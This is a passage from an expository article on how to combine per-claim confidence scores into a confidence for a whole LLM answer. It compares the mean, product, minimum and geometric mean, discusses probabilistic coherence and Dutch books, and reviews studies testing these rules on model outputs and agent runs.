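If errors are independent, the chance of no errors is 0.95²⁰ = 0.358, the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377, and the chance of exactly two is 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ = 0.189. That leaves 0.075 for three or more. The third row applies the same formulas to familiar and unfamiliar topics separately, then takes a weighted average. The chance of three or more errors is 0.001 on a familiar topic and 0.997 on an unfamiliar one, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.997 ≈ 0.101.

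Every row has an average of one error per answer and a mean credence of 0.95. But when errors cluster on unfamiliar topics, an answer is about 37 times as likely to contain five or more errors as when errors are independent, and the standard deviation of the number of errors rises from 0.97 to 2.53.

The probability that an answer contains k or more errors is at most the expected number of errors divided by k, since otherwise those answers alone would push the average too high. With one expected error, the chance of three or more is at most a third, and the chance of ten or more is at most a tenth. For at least one error the limit is 1, so the average alone can't rule out an error in every answer.

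### Averaging the claims and averaging the grades

Long-form factuality scores usually measure the share of claims that are true, so the obvious way to predict a score is to average the confidences in the claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) grades each claim 1 or 0, defines an answer's factuality as the mean grade, and uses the mean claim confidence as the confidence in the answer. Bouchard and colleagues also average the confidences and the grades.

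This can make a model's confidence look better calibrated than it is. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that the confidence of seven models was generally worse calibrated for single claims than for whole answers. In one test, a small Llama 3 model wrote biographies, and its confidence in each claim was the share of newly generated answers that supported it. The expected calibration error was 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for whole answers, and the Brier scores were 0.178 and 0.033.

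Part of that improvement comes from averaging, because overconfidence in one claim offsets underconfidence in another within the same answer. The square of the average difference between confidence and truth can never exceed the average of the squared differences. If a model gives each of 20 claims a confidence of 0.95 and 19 are true, the Brier score for the claims is 0.0475. The score for the whole answer is zero because the mean confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.95, but the reader still can't tell from these confidences which claim is false.

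### What length-normalised token probability measures

Programs that use token probabilities often take the geometric mean over all the tokens in an answer instead. One doubtful word affects this length-normalised probability even less than it affects an average over claims. If an answer has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, its score is 0.98. Lowering the probability of one token, such as the first digit of a drug dose, to 0.1 reduces the score only to 0.973. Bouchard and colleagues found that this score was almost unrelated to the measured factuality of biographies written by two Gemini models, but moderately related to it for two GPT models.

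A geometric mean can also combine claim credences:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the claims are independent, the geometric mean G is the credence that n equally certain claims would need to have the same joint probability. It is never higher than the ordinary mean, and very low credences reduce it more. With 19 claims at 0.99 and one at 0.2, the ordinary mean is 0.95 and the geometric mean is 0.91. Lowering the doubtful claim to 0.01 changes them to 0.94 and 0.79. If that claim's credence is 0, the geometric mean is 0, even though the other 19 claims are still at 0.99.

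The geometric mean is therefore not the expected share of true claims, and it must be raised to the power n to give the product. Some systems use both means. For models that expose token probabilities, Abbasli and colleagues take a geometric mean over the tokens in each claim and then, by default, an ordinary mean over the claims.

### A doubtful dose among safe claims

An answer about a medicine might contain 19 background facts with a credence of 0.99 each and a dose with a credence of 0.5. The mean credence is 0.966, which looks reassuring even though the dose is as likely to be wrong as right. With 49 background facts, the mean rises to 0.980, but the credence in the dose is still 0.5.

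In general, if n claims have a mean credence of m, adding k claims with a credence of q changes the mean to

(n × m + k × q) / (n + k),

which is higher than m whenever q is. A biography with 20 claims at 0.80 has a mean of 0.80. Padding it with 20 safe claims at 0.99, such as that its subject had parents, raises the mean to 0.895. The expected number of errors also rises, from 4 to 4.2.

Adding a claim to an answer can never raise the joint probability of its claims. By the lower Fréchet bound, ten claims at 0.98 have a joint probability of at least 0.8, and an eleventh at 0.98 lowers that minimum to 0.78, while the mean stays at 0.98. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio, in *How to believe long conjunctions of beliefs*, point out that adding a claim that is believable by itself can make the whole set too doubtful to believe.

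Factuality scores have the same weaknesses. The 2025 paper that compared two answers about the planets also introduced a test set of 6,733 queries, with answers slightly altered to omit or falsify key information. Existing factuality scores were insensitive to these errors. Zhengping Jiang and colleagues found in 2024 that adding obvious or repeated claims inflates scores such as FActScore. Their remedy, Core, selects claims for scoring by how informative and distinct they are.

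Removing claims can also raise the mean. The healthcare company CVS Health publishes software by Bouchard and colleagues that averages claim scores by default and offers the minimum as the only alternative. The software's tutorial, *Claim-QA Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, includes a short biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, split into 13 claims. The program turned each claim into a question, asked the model it several times, and scored how well the answers agreed. The mean score was 0.873, the lowest was 0.650, and the product of all 13 is about 0.147. These scores measure agreement and are not calibrated credences, but they show how much the results of the three rules can differ on a real answer.

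The program then dropped the six claims that scored below 0.85. This raised the mean to 0.986, partly by making the biography less informative. The program kept the vague claim that the queen is an influential figure in the monarchy, which scored 0.956. It cut her birth name, her service in the Royal Security Command and the claim that the king is also known as Rama X. That last claim is true, but when asked for the king's most commonly used name as monarch, the model sometimes gave his full formal name instead.

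### Weighting claims and rewarding coverage

One remedy is to give important claims more weight, as *MAD-Fact* does. If claim i has weight wᵢ, linearity gives the expected weighted share:

(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Giving the drug dose a weight of 10 and the 19 background facts a weight of 1 each lowers the answer's score from 0.966 to 0.821. Trivial claims could have a weight of zero, so that adding more of them would not change the score. Abbasli and colleagues in effect give a reasoning model's intermediate claims a weight of zero when they advise scoring only its final answer.

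The model that writes an answer shouldn't set the weights of its claims, because it could then give the least certain ones almost no weight. The right weights also vary between readers, since a date that is trivial to one may be the only reason another asked.

A separate problem is that a very short answer can have a very high share of true claims. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google proposed a score called F1@K, which also rewards an answer for the number of supported facts it contains, up to a target K. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that are supported, and recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, with a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

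F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a target of 40 facts, an answer with only five facts, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.125 and a score of 0.22. An answer with 36 supported facts out of 40 scores 0.90. An answer with five useful facts and 35 trivial ones, all supported, would score 1. Counting facts discourages answers that say too little, but discouraging padding also requires importance weights or a filter like Core.

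### Dividing the same text differently

How a program divides an answer into claims doesn't change how reliable the text is, so it shouldn't change confidence in the text as a whole. For example, an answer might state that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932, with a credence of 0.90, and that its arch spans 503 metres, with a credence of 0.98. We assume that the date and the span are independent. Splitting the date gives a claim about the year at 0.95 and one about the month at 0.92. The probability that both are right is still 0.90, because an error in one often comes with an error in the other.

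| How the program lists the claims | Mean | Minimum | Product of credences | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, span | 0.940 | 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Year, month, span | 0.950 | 0.92 | 0.857 | 0.882 |
| Date, date again, span | 0.927 | 0.90 | 0.794 | 0.882 |
| Date, span, span again | 0.953 | 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.882 |

Splitting the date raises the mean, and repeating a claim moves the mean towards that claim's credence. Someone could bring the mean arbitrarily close to 0.90 or 0.98 with enough repetition.

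Only the joint probability stays fixed. It is the probability that everything in the text is true, which is the same for every faithful list of claims. The mean in each row correctly gives the expected share of listed claims that are true, but the share itself depends on the list. If the bridge opened in April 1932 and the span is right, one of two claims is true on the first list and two of three on the second.

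The same thing happens with real answers. Bouchard and colleagues divided biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash into claims and, separately, into sentences. They found that 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences, mainly because one false detail can make a whole sentence incorrect. The comparison isn't exact, because they dropped subjective claims but kept all the sentences. Still, a share of 0.72 means little to a reader who doesn't know whether it refers to claims or sentences.

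Weights can correct for duplicate claims but not for split ones. If two copies of a claim share its original weight, the weighted mean stays the same. But a half-right date gets no credit as one claim and half credit when split into two, even if the two claims share its original weight.

### Believing that most of it is true

Philosophers have defended views close to the average rule as accounts of what an author believes. Leitgeb, for example, suggests that someone who writes a long book believes only that the vast majority of its statements are true, which is consistent with believing that at least one is false.

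Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, explains how to state exactly an author's belief that most of their claims are true. With four claims and a required majority of three, the author believes that claims 1, 2 and 3 are true, or 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4. The context determines how large the majority must be, and the author doesn't have to name a number.

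The mean alone justifies a modest belief about how many claims are true. For 20 claims at 0.95, the chance of ten or more errors is at most 0.1, so the chance that at least 11 claims are true is at least 0.9, however the errors depend on one another. Stronger beliefs require knowing how errors are spread across answers. A reader who requires a probability of 0.95 for belief may believe that at least 17 of the 20 claims are true if errors are independent, but only that at least 12 are true if errors cluster on unfamiliar topics.

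Cevolani objects that a belief about the majority is too weak to count as a good approximation to the truth, because it contains too little information about the subject. Someone who believes only that at least 17 of 20 dates are right has no belief about when any particular event happened. Leitgeb's account applies to long series of statements, so a person who asserts a single date is still asserting that the date is right. But people often consult a long answer for just one of its claims, and then they need a belief about that claim rather than about the majority.

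### Believing that it is close to the truth

Cevolani instead proposes that the author does believe the whole book, as the best available approximation to the truth. He relies on truthlikeness, an idea the philosopher Karl Popper introduced to explain how a false theory can still be progress. Newton's theory is false, but it seems closer to the whole truth than the true statement that planets orbit the sun, because it contains far more correct information. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Supplement to Truthlikeness*, distinguish being true from being the truth, which is ideally the complete true answer to the question being investigated.

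In Cevolani's simplest version, the subject consists of N basic yes-or-no questions, and a book or an answer takes a position on some of them. If T of its claims are true and F are false, its truthlikeness is

(T − φF) / N,

where φ (phi) is the penalty for a falsehood relative to the reward for a truth. By linearity, a claim with credence p adds (p − φ(1 − p))/N to the expected total. This is positive when p is above φ/(φ + 1). An author who wants the highest expected truthlikeness should therefore include every claim above that threshold and no others. Cevolani also requires p to be above 0.5, so that a very low penalty can't lead the author to include both a claim and its negation. With φ = 9, the threshold is 0.9, the same as under the scoring scheme in which a true belief earns one point and a false one loses nine.

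For an answer of n claims with mean credence m, the expected truthlikeness is

(n/N) × [m − φ(1 − m)].

This score combines the average rule with a reward for coverage. If the subject has 50 basic questions and φ is 9, an answer with 20 claims at 0.95 confidence each scores 0.20, while an answer with five claims at 0.99 each scores 0.09. The mean alone would favour the shorter answer. Dependence between the claims doesn't affect this score, just as it doesn't affect the mean.

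In *Probability, approximate truth, and truthlikeness* (2017), Cevolani and Schurz combine these three ideas in an account of rational belief that they consider better than Leitgeb's. *Truthlikeness and the Lottery Paradox via the Preface Paradox* (2018) extends their approach to lotteries, where the drawback of believing something merely because it is close to the truth is easiest to see. Each ticket in a 20-ticket lottery has a 0.95 chance of losing, above the threshold of 0.9. Under Cevolani's simple rule, a person should therefore believe that every ticket will lose, even though they are certain that one will win. This belief has a truthlikeness of (19 − 9)/20 = 0.5 whichever ticket wins.

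Cevolani accepts that people can rationally believe things they think are false, and points out that scientists hold on to theories with known flaws. One could object that this is acceptance rather than belief, as when an engineer uses Newton's theory to design a bridge. Cevolani replies that the engineer's aim is practical, whereas the author he discusses aims at the truth.

Believing that a text is close to the truth as a whole doesn't make every conclusion drawn from it safe. For example, the reports in Adams and Levine's telephone survey are probably close to the truth as a whole, but the exact count that follows from them is still probably false.

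Truthlikeness also depends on how one divides the subject into basic questions. The philosopher David Miller made this objection in the 1970s with an example about the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather gets two of the three conditions right, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather gets none right. Suppose we instead ask whether it is hot, whether it is "hot and rainy or cold and dry", and whether it is "hot and windy or cold and still". The true answer to all three questions is yes. The first forecast implies no to all three, so it gets them all wrong. The second implies no to the first question and yes to the other two, so it gets two of three right.

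Most people would call Miller's questions unnatural, and a program that splits answers into claims would be unlikely to produce them. But even with natural units, the share of a biography that is correct depends on whether a program counts claims or sentences.

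## What coherence requires, and whether models meet it

If a confidence number for a whole answer is meant as the probability that every claim in it is true, it has to be coherent with the credences in those claims. Credences are coherent if a single assignment of probabilities could agree with all of them. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the example of tomorrow's weather, where the credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the credence in "rainy". The credence in "warm and rainy" must also be at least the credence in "warm" plus the credence in "rainy", minus 1, which is the lower Fréchet bound for two claims.

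Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in claim A, 0.9 in claim B and 0.6 in "A and B". It gives each claim a 0.1 chance of being false, so its credence that both are true should be at least 0.8. Philosophers have two main arguments against such credences. The first is that someone who bets according to them can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. The second is that some other set of credences would be more accurate whichever of the claims are true.

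### A set of bets that always loses

The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It treats a credence as a fair price, so someone with a credence of 0.9 in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.9, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of these trades, each at a price the person considers fair, that together lose them money whatever happens.

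In the example, a trader sells the model a ticket on A and a ticket on B for 0.9 each, and buys a ticket on "A and B" from it for 0.6. These trades leave the trader with 1.2 before any ticket pays out.

| What is true | Trader pays out | Trader collects | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Only one claim | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither claim | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The trader wins at least 0.2, the amount by which 0.6 falls short of the lower bound. De Finetti proved that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of credences exactly when they are incoherent.

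A chatbot has no money and doesn't have to bet, so the threat isn't literal. But anyone who acts on the numbers has a similar problem. An editor who prints only answers with at least a 0.7 probability of being fully correct would reject this one based on the direct figure of 0.6, but would print it based on the credences in A and B, which imply a figure of at least 0.8.

### Credences that score better in every case

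The accuracy argument is based on Brier scores rather than betting. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better however the facts turn out. In the example, these are 0.833 for A, 0.833 for B and 0.667 for "A and B".

| What is true | Brier score of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | Brier score of 0.833, 0.833, 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Only one claim | 0.393 | 0.389 |
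| Neither claim | 0.660 | 0.611 |

Lower scores are better, so the replacement does better in every row. We can see why by plotting the three credences as a point in space. The coherent points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the possible patterns of true and false. Moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest point in it brings us closer to every corner, including the one that matches the truth.

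Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the same holds for every proper scoring rule, as Hess and Levine explain. Different rules give different replacements, so the argument shows that the original three numbers can be improved, but not which numbers to hold instead. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the credence given to what happened, gives about 0.85, 0.85 and 0.70 here.

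The guaranteed gain is also small, only 0.0044 here, even though the credence in "A and B" is 0.2 too low. Not every coherent replacement brings a gain. One obvious repair, keeping the credences in A and B and raising the credence in "A and B" to 0.8, worsens the Brier score from 0.393 to 0.487 if only one claim is true. Someone who corrects only the whole-answer number assumes that the claim credences were right.

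A better Brier score does not always mean more correct yes-or-no answers. Dragonevskiy replaced a small model's credences with the nearest coherent ones. When the credences were in a claim and its negation, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. When they were in two wordings of the same claim, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because forcing the two to agree sometimes changed a borderline answer from correct to incorrect.

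### What coherence leaves open

Coherence requires the credence in "all these claims are true" to lie within the Fréchet bounds. For an answer with 20 claims, each at 0.95, those bounds are 0 and 0.95. The product (0.36), the figure for a model that knows some topics better than others (0.74) and the minimum (0.95) are all coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine which to use.

If the average credence is higher than the lowest one, as it is for the answer with the doubtful drug dose, coherence does rule out reporting the average as the probability that every claim is true.

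The range narrows when the model also gives credences in combinations of claims. If every pair among the 20 claims has a credence of 0.9025, as independence would imply, the probability that all 20 are true must be between 0.0475 and 0.475. It is 0.475 if 47.5% of answers have no errors, 5% have one and 47.5% have two. It is 0.0475 if 95% of answers have one error, 0.25% have all 20 claims wrong and the rest have no errors. Only a full chain of conditional credences, like the one in Carlsmith's forecast, fixes the probability.

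Credences can be coherent even when outright beliefs are inconsistent, as in the preface paradox.

Coherence is easy to check for 20 unrelated claims. Any credences in them are coherent, and a credence in the whole answer only has to fall within the two bounds. If the claims are logically connected, a full check is harder because it has to consider which of about a million patterns of true and false are possible. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Dragonevskiy points out that checking a fixed number of claims at a time remains manageable, so this is the practical option.

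Such local checks can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a composer was born in Warsaw, 0.5 that she was born in Kraków and 0.5 that she was born in Łódź. She was born in at most one of these cities, so the credences should add up to no more than 1. Checking any two of them finds no problem, because they add up to exactly 1, but all three add up to 1.5.

Even a full coherence check would not show whether a model's credences fit the facts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd but coherent. Conversely, a model that gives 0.7 to every claim can be calibrated, but its credences are incoherent if it also gives 0.7 to the claims' negations.

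### Asking separately and asking together

Early tests found that models often break the rules of probability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) compared models' judgments with identities that any coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. The judgments deviated systematically, in ways that resembled human errors. Models' repeated judgments of the same event also varied most when the event had a moderate probability, as people's do.

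Newer models still give incoherent probabilities when the questions come in separate conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, using ten scenarios to test each of three rules. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, a stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. In separate chats, the answers broke the rule in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

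When the questions came in a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. These counts include violations of any size, so a gap of one percentage point counts the same as a gap of 23. A few of the paired wordings also differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a model may reasonably give the two outcomes different probabilities.

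Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of the incoherence. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Each model answered 14 related questions about each of 100 cases, with every question in a separate session. They then computed the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, so a trader who stakes a third of a unit on each of the three bets is sure to win about 0.011 units.

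This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single forecast. In the example with A and B, the profit is 0.2 on three units staked, or 0.067 per unit, and moving each of the three credences by 0.067 is enough to make them coherent.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The forecasts thus needed corrections of about 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model and about 20 for the least coherent. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though Brier scores varied much less across models, from 0.197 to 0.216.

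Adding questions about combinations of events made the answers less coherent, which matters for long answers because "every claim is true" is a claim about a combination. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would do together, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so they also compared question sets of equal size. Sets with tighter logical links still allowed higher guaranteed profits.

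Profits also rose when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. They rose most when the user offered a gut feeling of 70% or expressed optimism about the stock. Randomness wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions in a single request.

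The easiest way to get coherent confidence numbers for a long answer is to ask for them all at once. King and colleagues rate each claim in a separate call, the setup in which these experiments found the most incoherence. However, a model that has its earlier numbers in context may simply multiply them to get its confidence in the whole answer. The result is coherent but too low if errors cluster on unfamiliar topics.

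### Two-step questions and rival answers

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested the product rule in its conditional form. They used two-step questions such as "In which country was the director of this film born?", which normally require identifying the director and then knowing where that person was born. They compared a model's confidence in its answer to the full question with the product of its confidence in the right director and its confidence about the birthplace once they had told it who the director was.

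The main model was a reasoning version of Qwen with 30 billion parameters. It answered each question 16 times, and the researchers took the share of matching answers as its confidence. Its confidence in the full question differed from the product by 0.257 on average. In 31% of cases, its confidence was higher for the full question than for the easier second part. Five other models, tested on fewer questions, had average gaps of 0.24 to 0.32 and showed the same reversal in 14% to 40% of cases.

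When the researchers asked the Qwen model to state its confidence, the gap was only 0.060 and the ordering failed in 4.9% of cases. But nearly all the stated confidences were close to 1, so their products were close to 1 too. The same confidences failed badly on another test, which requires the confidences in different answers to one question to add up to 1. The total missed 1 by an average of 5.06, which is roughly what happens when a model gives six rival answers and is almost certain of each.

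The figures for repeated answers probably overstate the incoherence, because sixteen answers give a noisy estimate. If a model's most common answer had a true frequency of 80% on both the full question and the second part, the estimate for the full question would be higher by chance about 41% of the time. Noise of this size would also produce an average gap from the product of about 0.13, so it explains only part of the observed 0.257. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are not noise, because taking more samples made them larger, but they report this for reworded questions rather than two-step ones.

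The other reason is that the test can penalise a model for being wrong rather than incoherent. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Smith directed a film that Jones in fact directed, and knows that Smith was born in Canada. Asked where the director was born, it answers "Canada" almost every time. When told that Jones was the director, it may not know where Jones was born, so its confidence drops. This is coherent, but the test counts it as a violation of both rules. The 31% includes any such cases, and nobody has yet measured how many there are.

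Rival answers are a cleaner test, because they can't all be true whatever the model knows. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, describe a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might report 60% confidence when asked whether he was born in 1980, and 60% again when asked about 1990. They call this suggestibility, meaning that merely seeing a claim in the question makes the model more inclined to accept it.

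As a remedy, they ask the model to come up with conflicting alternatives to each claim and to give its confidence in the claim and each alternative. If these confidences add up to more than 1, they divide each one by the total. For example, if three different birth years get 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 1.5, so the confidence in the first year falls from 0.6 to 0.4. They then average the result with the share of repeated answers that agree. On biographies by two small models, this reduced the calibration error for single claims by an average of 0.055 compared with the next best method.

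The method works partly because incoherence is a sign of ignorance. In a test with 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence across rival answers was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability, which requires the credence in a claim to equal its weighted average over the possible cases, such as familiar and unfamiliar topics. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven leading models. Persistent incoherence on a question was also a sign that the model was wrong about it, and was unrelated to how long the model had reasoned.

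Coherence checks need no answer key, so they are useful for answers that nobody has verified. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, ran theirs on forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead. But a model that is confidently and consistently wrong will still pass these checks.

### Training models to be coherent

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text produces incoherence even if the model learns perfectly. Suppose 70% of the authors who write formally assert a claim, compared with 30% of those who write informally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will have a credence of 0.7 in the claim when someone asks formally and 0.3 when someone asks informally, although a user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A trader can sell the model a bet on the claim at 0.7, buy it back at 0.3 and gain 0.4 whether the claim is true or not. More data doesn't help, because the model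 is already predicting the text correctly.

The proposed solution is a training penalty equal to the profit a trader could make. In a first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with this penalty, using bets on claims and their negations and bets on the same claim in two question formats. The guaranteed profit on new negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the same model trained only to answer factual questions.

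But two of the four training runs reached coherence in a useless way. A model can avoid every such bet by giving everything a credence of 0.5, or by giving extreme credences that agree with one another but not with the facts. Both happened, and these runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining facts together.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the profit on negations fell to 0.0015, and the profit from asking the same thing in two formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without either penalty. Two of the ten runs collapsed. The same settings were less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four ended close to guessing on factual questions. A small follow-up with other settings had no such failures.

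The results are less encouraging for whole answers. The training in the first experiment did not include conjunctions, and the profit on them barely changed, from 0.070 for the original model to 0.069 after training. A model that has learned that its credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1 hasn't necessarily learned how its credence that 20 claims are all true should relate to its credence in each one.

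Extreme confidence can also make a model look coherent without this training. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no measured incoherence on most types of question, but nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1. When it compared the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, which it knew less well, the typical guaranteed profit was 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. For example, a model that gives 0.93 to both a claim and its negation reaches 0.43. Low measured incoherence is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the credences and a measure of their accuracy.

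### How much incoherence is acceptable

No person or model is coherent about everything, and the difficulty of checking for full coherence suggests that none could be. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) notes that critics use this to dismiss coherence as a standard for real thinkers. The usual theory strengthens their objection because it only separates perfectly coherent credences from all the rest. Staffel, Glauber De Bona and others have developed ways to measure how incoherent a set of credences is, so that reasoners with limited abilities can aim to get closer to the ideal.

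This is only good advice if getting closer to coherence brings some benefit. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises Staffel's answer: from any incoherent credences, some step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve accuracy and reduce the possible betting loss. Konek thinks the strategy needs a small change. In the example with A and B, going halfway to the replacement gives credences of 0.867, 0.867 and 0.633. This reduces the trader's guaranteed profit from 0.2 to 0.1 and improves the Brier score in every row of the table.

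The guarantee covers only some steps, though. Raising "A and B" to 0.8 removes all the incoherence but can make the score worse. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises the further difficulty that new evidence can magnify incoherence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.10 that a letter is a forgery, 0.06 that it is a nineteenth-century forgery and 0.06 that it is a twentieth-century one, with no other possibilities. The parts exceed the whole by 0.02. If a laboratory shows that the letter is forged, the standard way of updating divides each part by 0.10. Both become 0.6, and the excess grows to 0.2. If the letter turns out to be genuine, the excess disappears, so how incoherent the person ends up depends partly on luck.

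Matta and colleagues take the strict view that numbers that break the probability rules have no consistent reading as probabilities, so nobody can rely on them to decide when a model should decline to answer or pass a question to a stronger model. Filbry and colleagues also treat every violation alike, on the grounds that a trader can turn any guaranteed profit into a large one by raising the stakes.

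Taken literally, this standard would rule out rounding. Someone who gives three equally likely suspects 0.33 each has credences that add up to 0.99, and a trader could profit from the missing 0.01, yet the numbers are good enough for nearly any decision. The strict view also treats forecasts that need a correction of 0.002 the same as forecasts that need one of 0.199, although the smaller error will rarely mislead anyone and the larger one often could.

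The approximate view is more sensible here, provided the tolerance depends on the decision. With a cut-off of 0.7, the editor makes the same decision whether the credence in "A and B" is 0.79 or 0.80, even though 0.79 is incoherent. A credence of 0.6 changes the decision, and the editor then has to find out which of the three numbers is wrong. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position on a different kind of coherence, between a model's current predictions and its expected predictions after more data. They found that incoherence indicates how easily a decision could go differently, while the resulting loss depends mainly on how accurate the predictions are.

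## What happened when the rules were compared on model outputs

Coherence often allows a wide range of confidence values for a whole answer, so choosing between the rules takes experiments. Researchers have tested the rules on AI agents' work, solutions to mathematics problems and biographies, comparing the combined confidence with how correct the work turned out to be. The product best predicted whether an agent's task had succeeded. The average best predicted something different, the share of an answer that was correct, so the two results don't conflict.

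### Predicting whether an agent succeeded

The experiment by King and colleagues suits the product rule, because an agent's task fails if any one of its requirements fails. They collected runs by three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3) on two sets of tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym contains office work, such as opening a human resources case and notifying the employee, and SWE-Smith contains artificial software problems. An automatic check recorded whether each run succeeded. Qwen-3.8 27B, an open model that was given only the record of the run, split the claim that the run succeeded into requirements and rated each one. King and colleagues combined the same ratings in different ways, so the differences in this table come only from the rule.

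| Rule | Calibration error, EnterpriseOps-Gym | AUROC, EnterpriseOps-Gym | Calibration error, SWE-Smith | AUROC, SWE-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

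The figures cover 192 runs on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 187 on SWE-Smith. The product has the lowest calibration error on both, though it only narrowly beats the lower bound on SWE-Smith. The mean does badly because one failed requirement barely lowers it, just as one doubtful drug dose barely lowers the average for a long answer.

King and colleagues also calculated what a user would gain by acting on each number. A user gains one point for accepting a successful run and nothing for rejecting a run. For accepting a failed run, a user who requires a confidence of 0.5 loses one point, and a user who requires 0.9 loses nine. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the average score per run over all such thresholds was 0.08 points with the product, -0.07 with the minimum and -0.43 with the mean. Users who relied on the minimum or the mean would have done better to reject every run. On SWE-Smith, the averages were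 0.29 with the product, 0.17 with the minimum and 0.08 with the mean.

The minimum and the mean nevertheless ranked the EnterpriseOps-Gym runs better, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, against 0.67 for the product. They would therefore be slightly more useful to someone who only has time to check the most doubtful runs. One possible reason is that the product falls as the number of requirements grows, and that number depends partly on how finely Qwen splits the task. Five requirements at 0.95 have a product of 0.77, and fifteen have a product of 0.46, even if the two tasks are equally hard. The difference in AUROC could also be due to chance, since an AUROC from 192 runs has a standard error of roughly 0.04. On SWE-Smith, every rule ranked the runs only a little better than chance.

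The table may favour the product, the rule King and colleagues adopted, because they had already used these runs while first writing their prompts. They also did not repeat the comparison on their main test tasks, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the table. They also tried a method by Bairu Hou and colleagues that learns from labelled examples how a model's ratings relate to the truth. Its calibration error was lower than the product's on SWE-Smith, at 0.07, but higher on EnterpriseOps-Gym, at 0.25.

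### Splits that are not exact conjunctions

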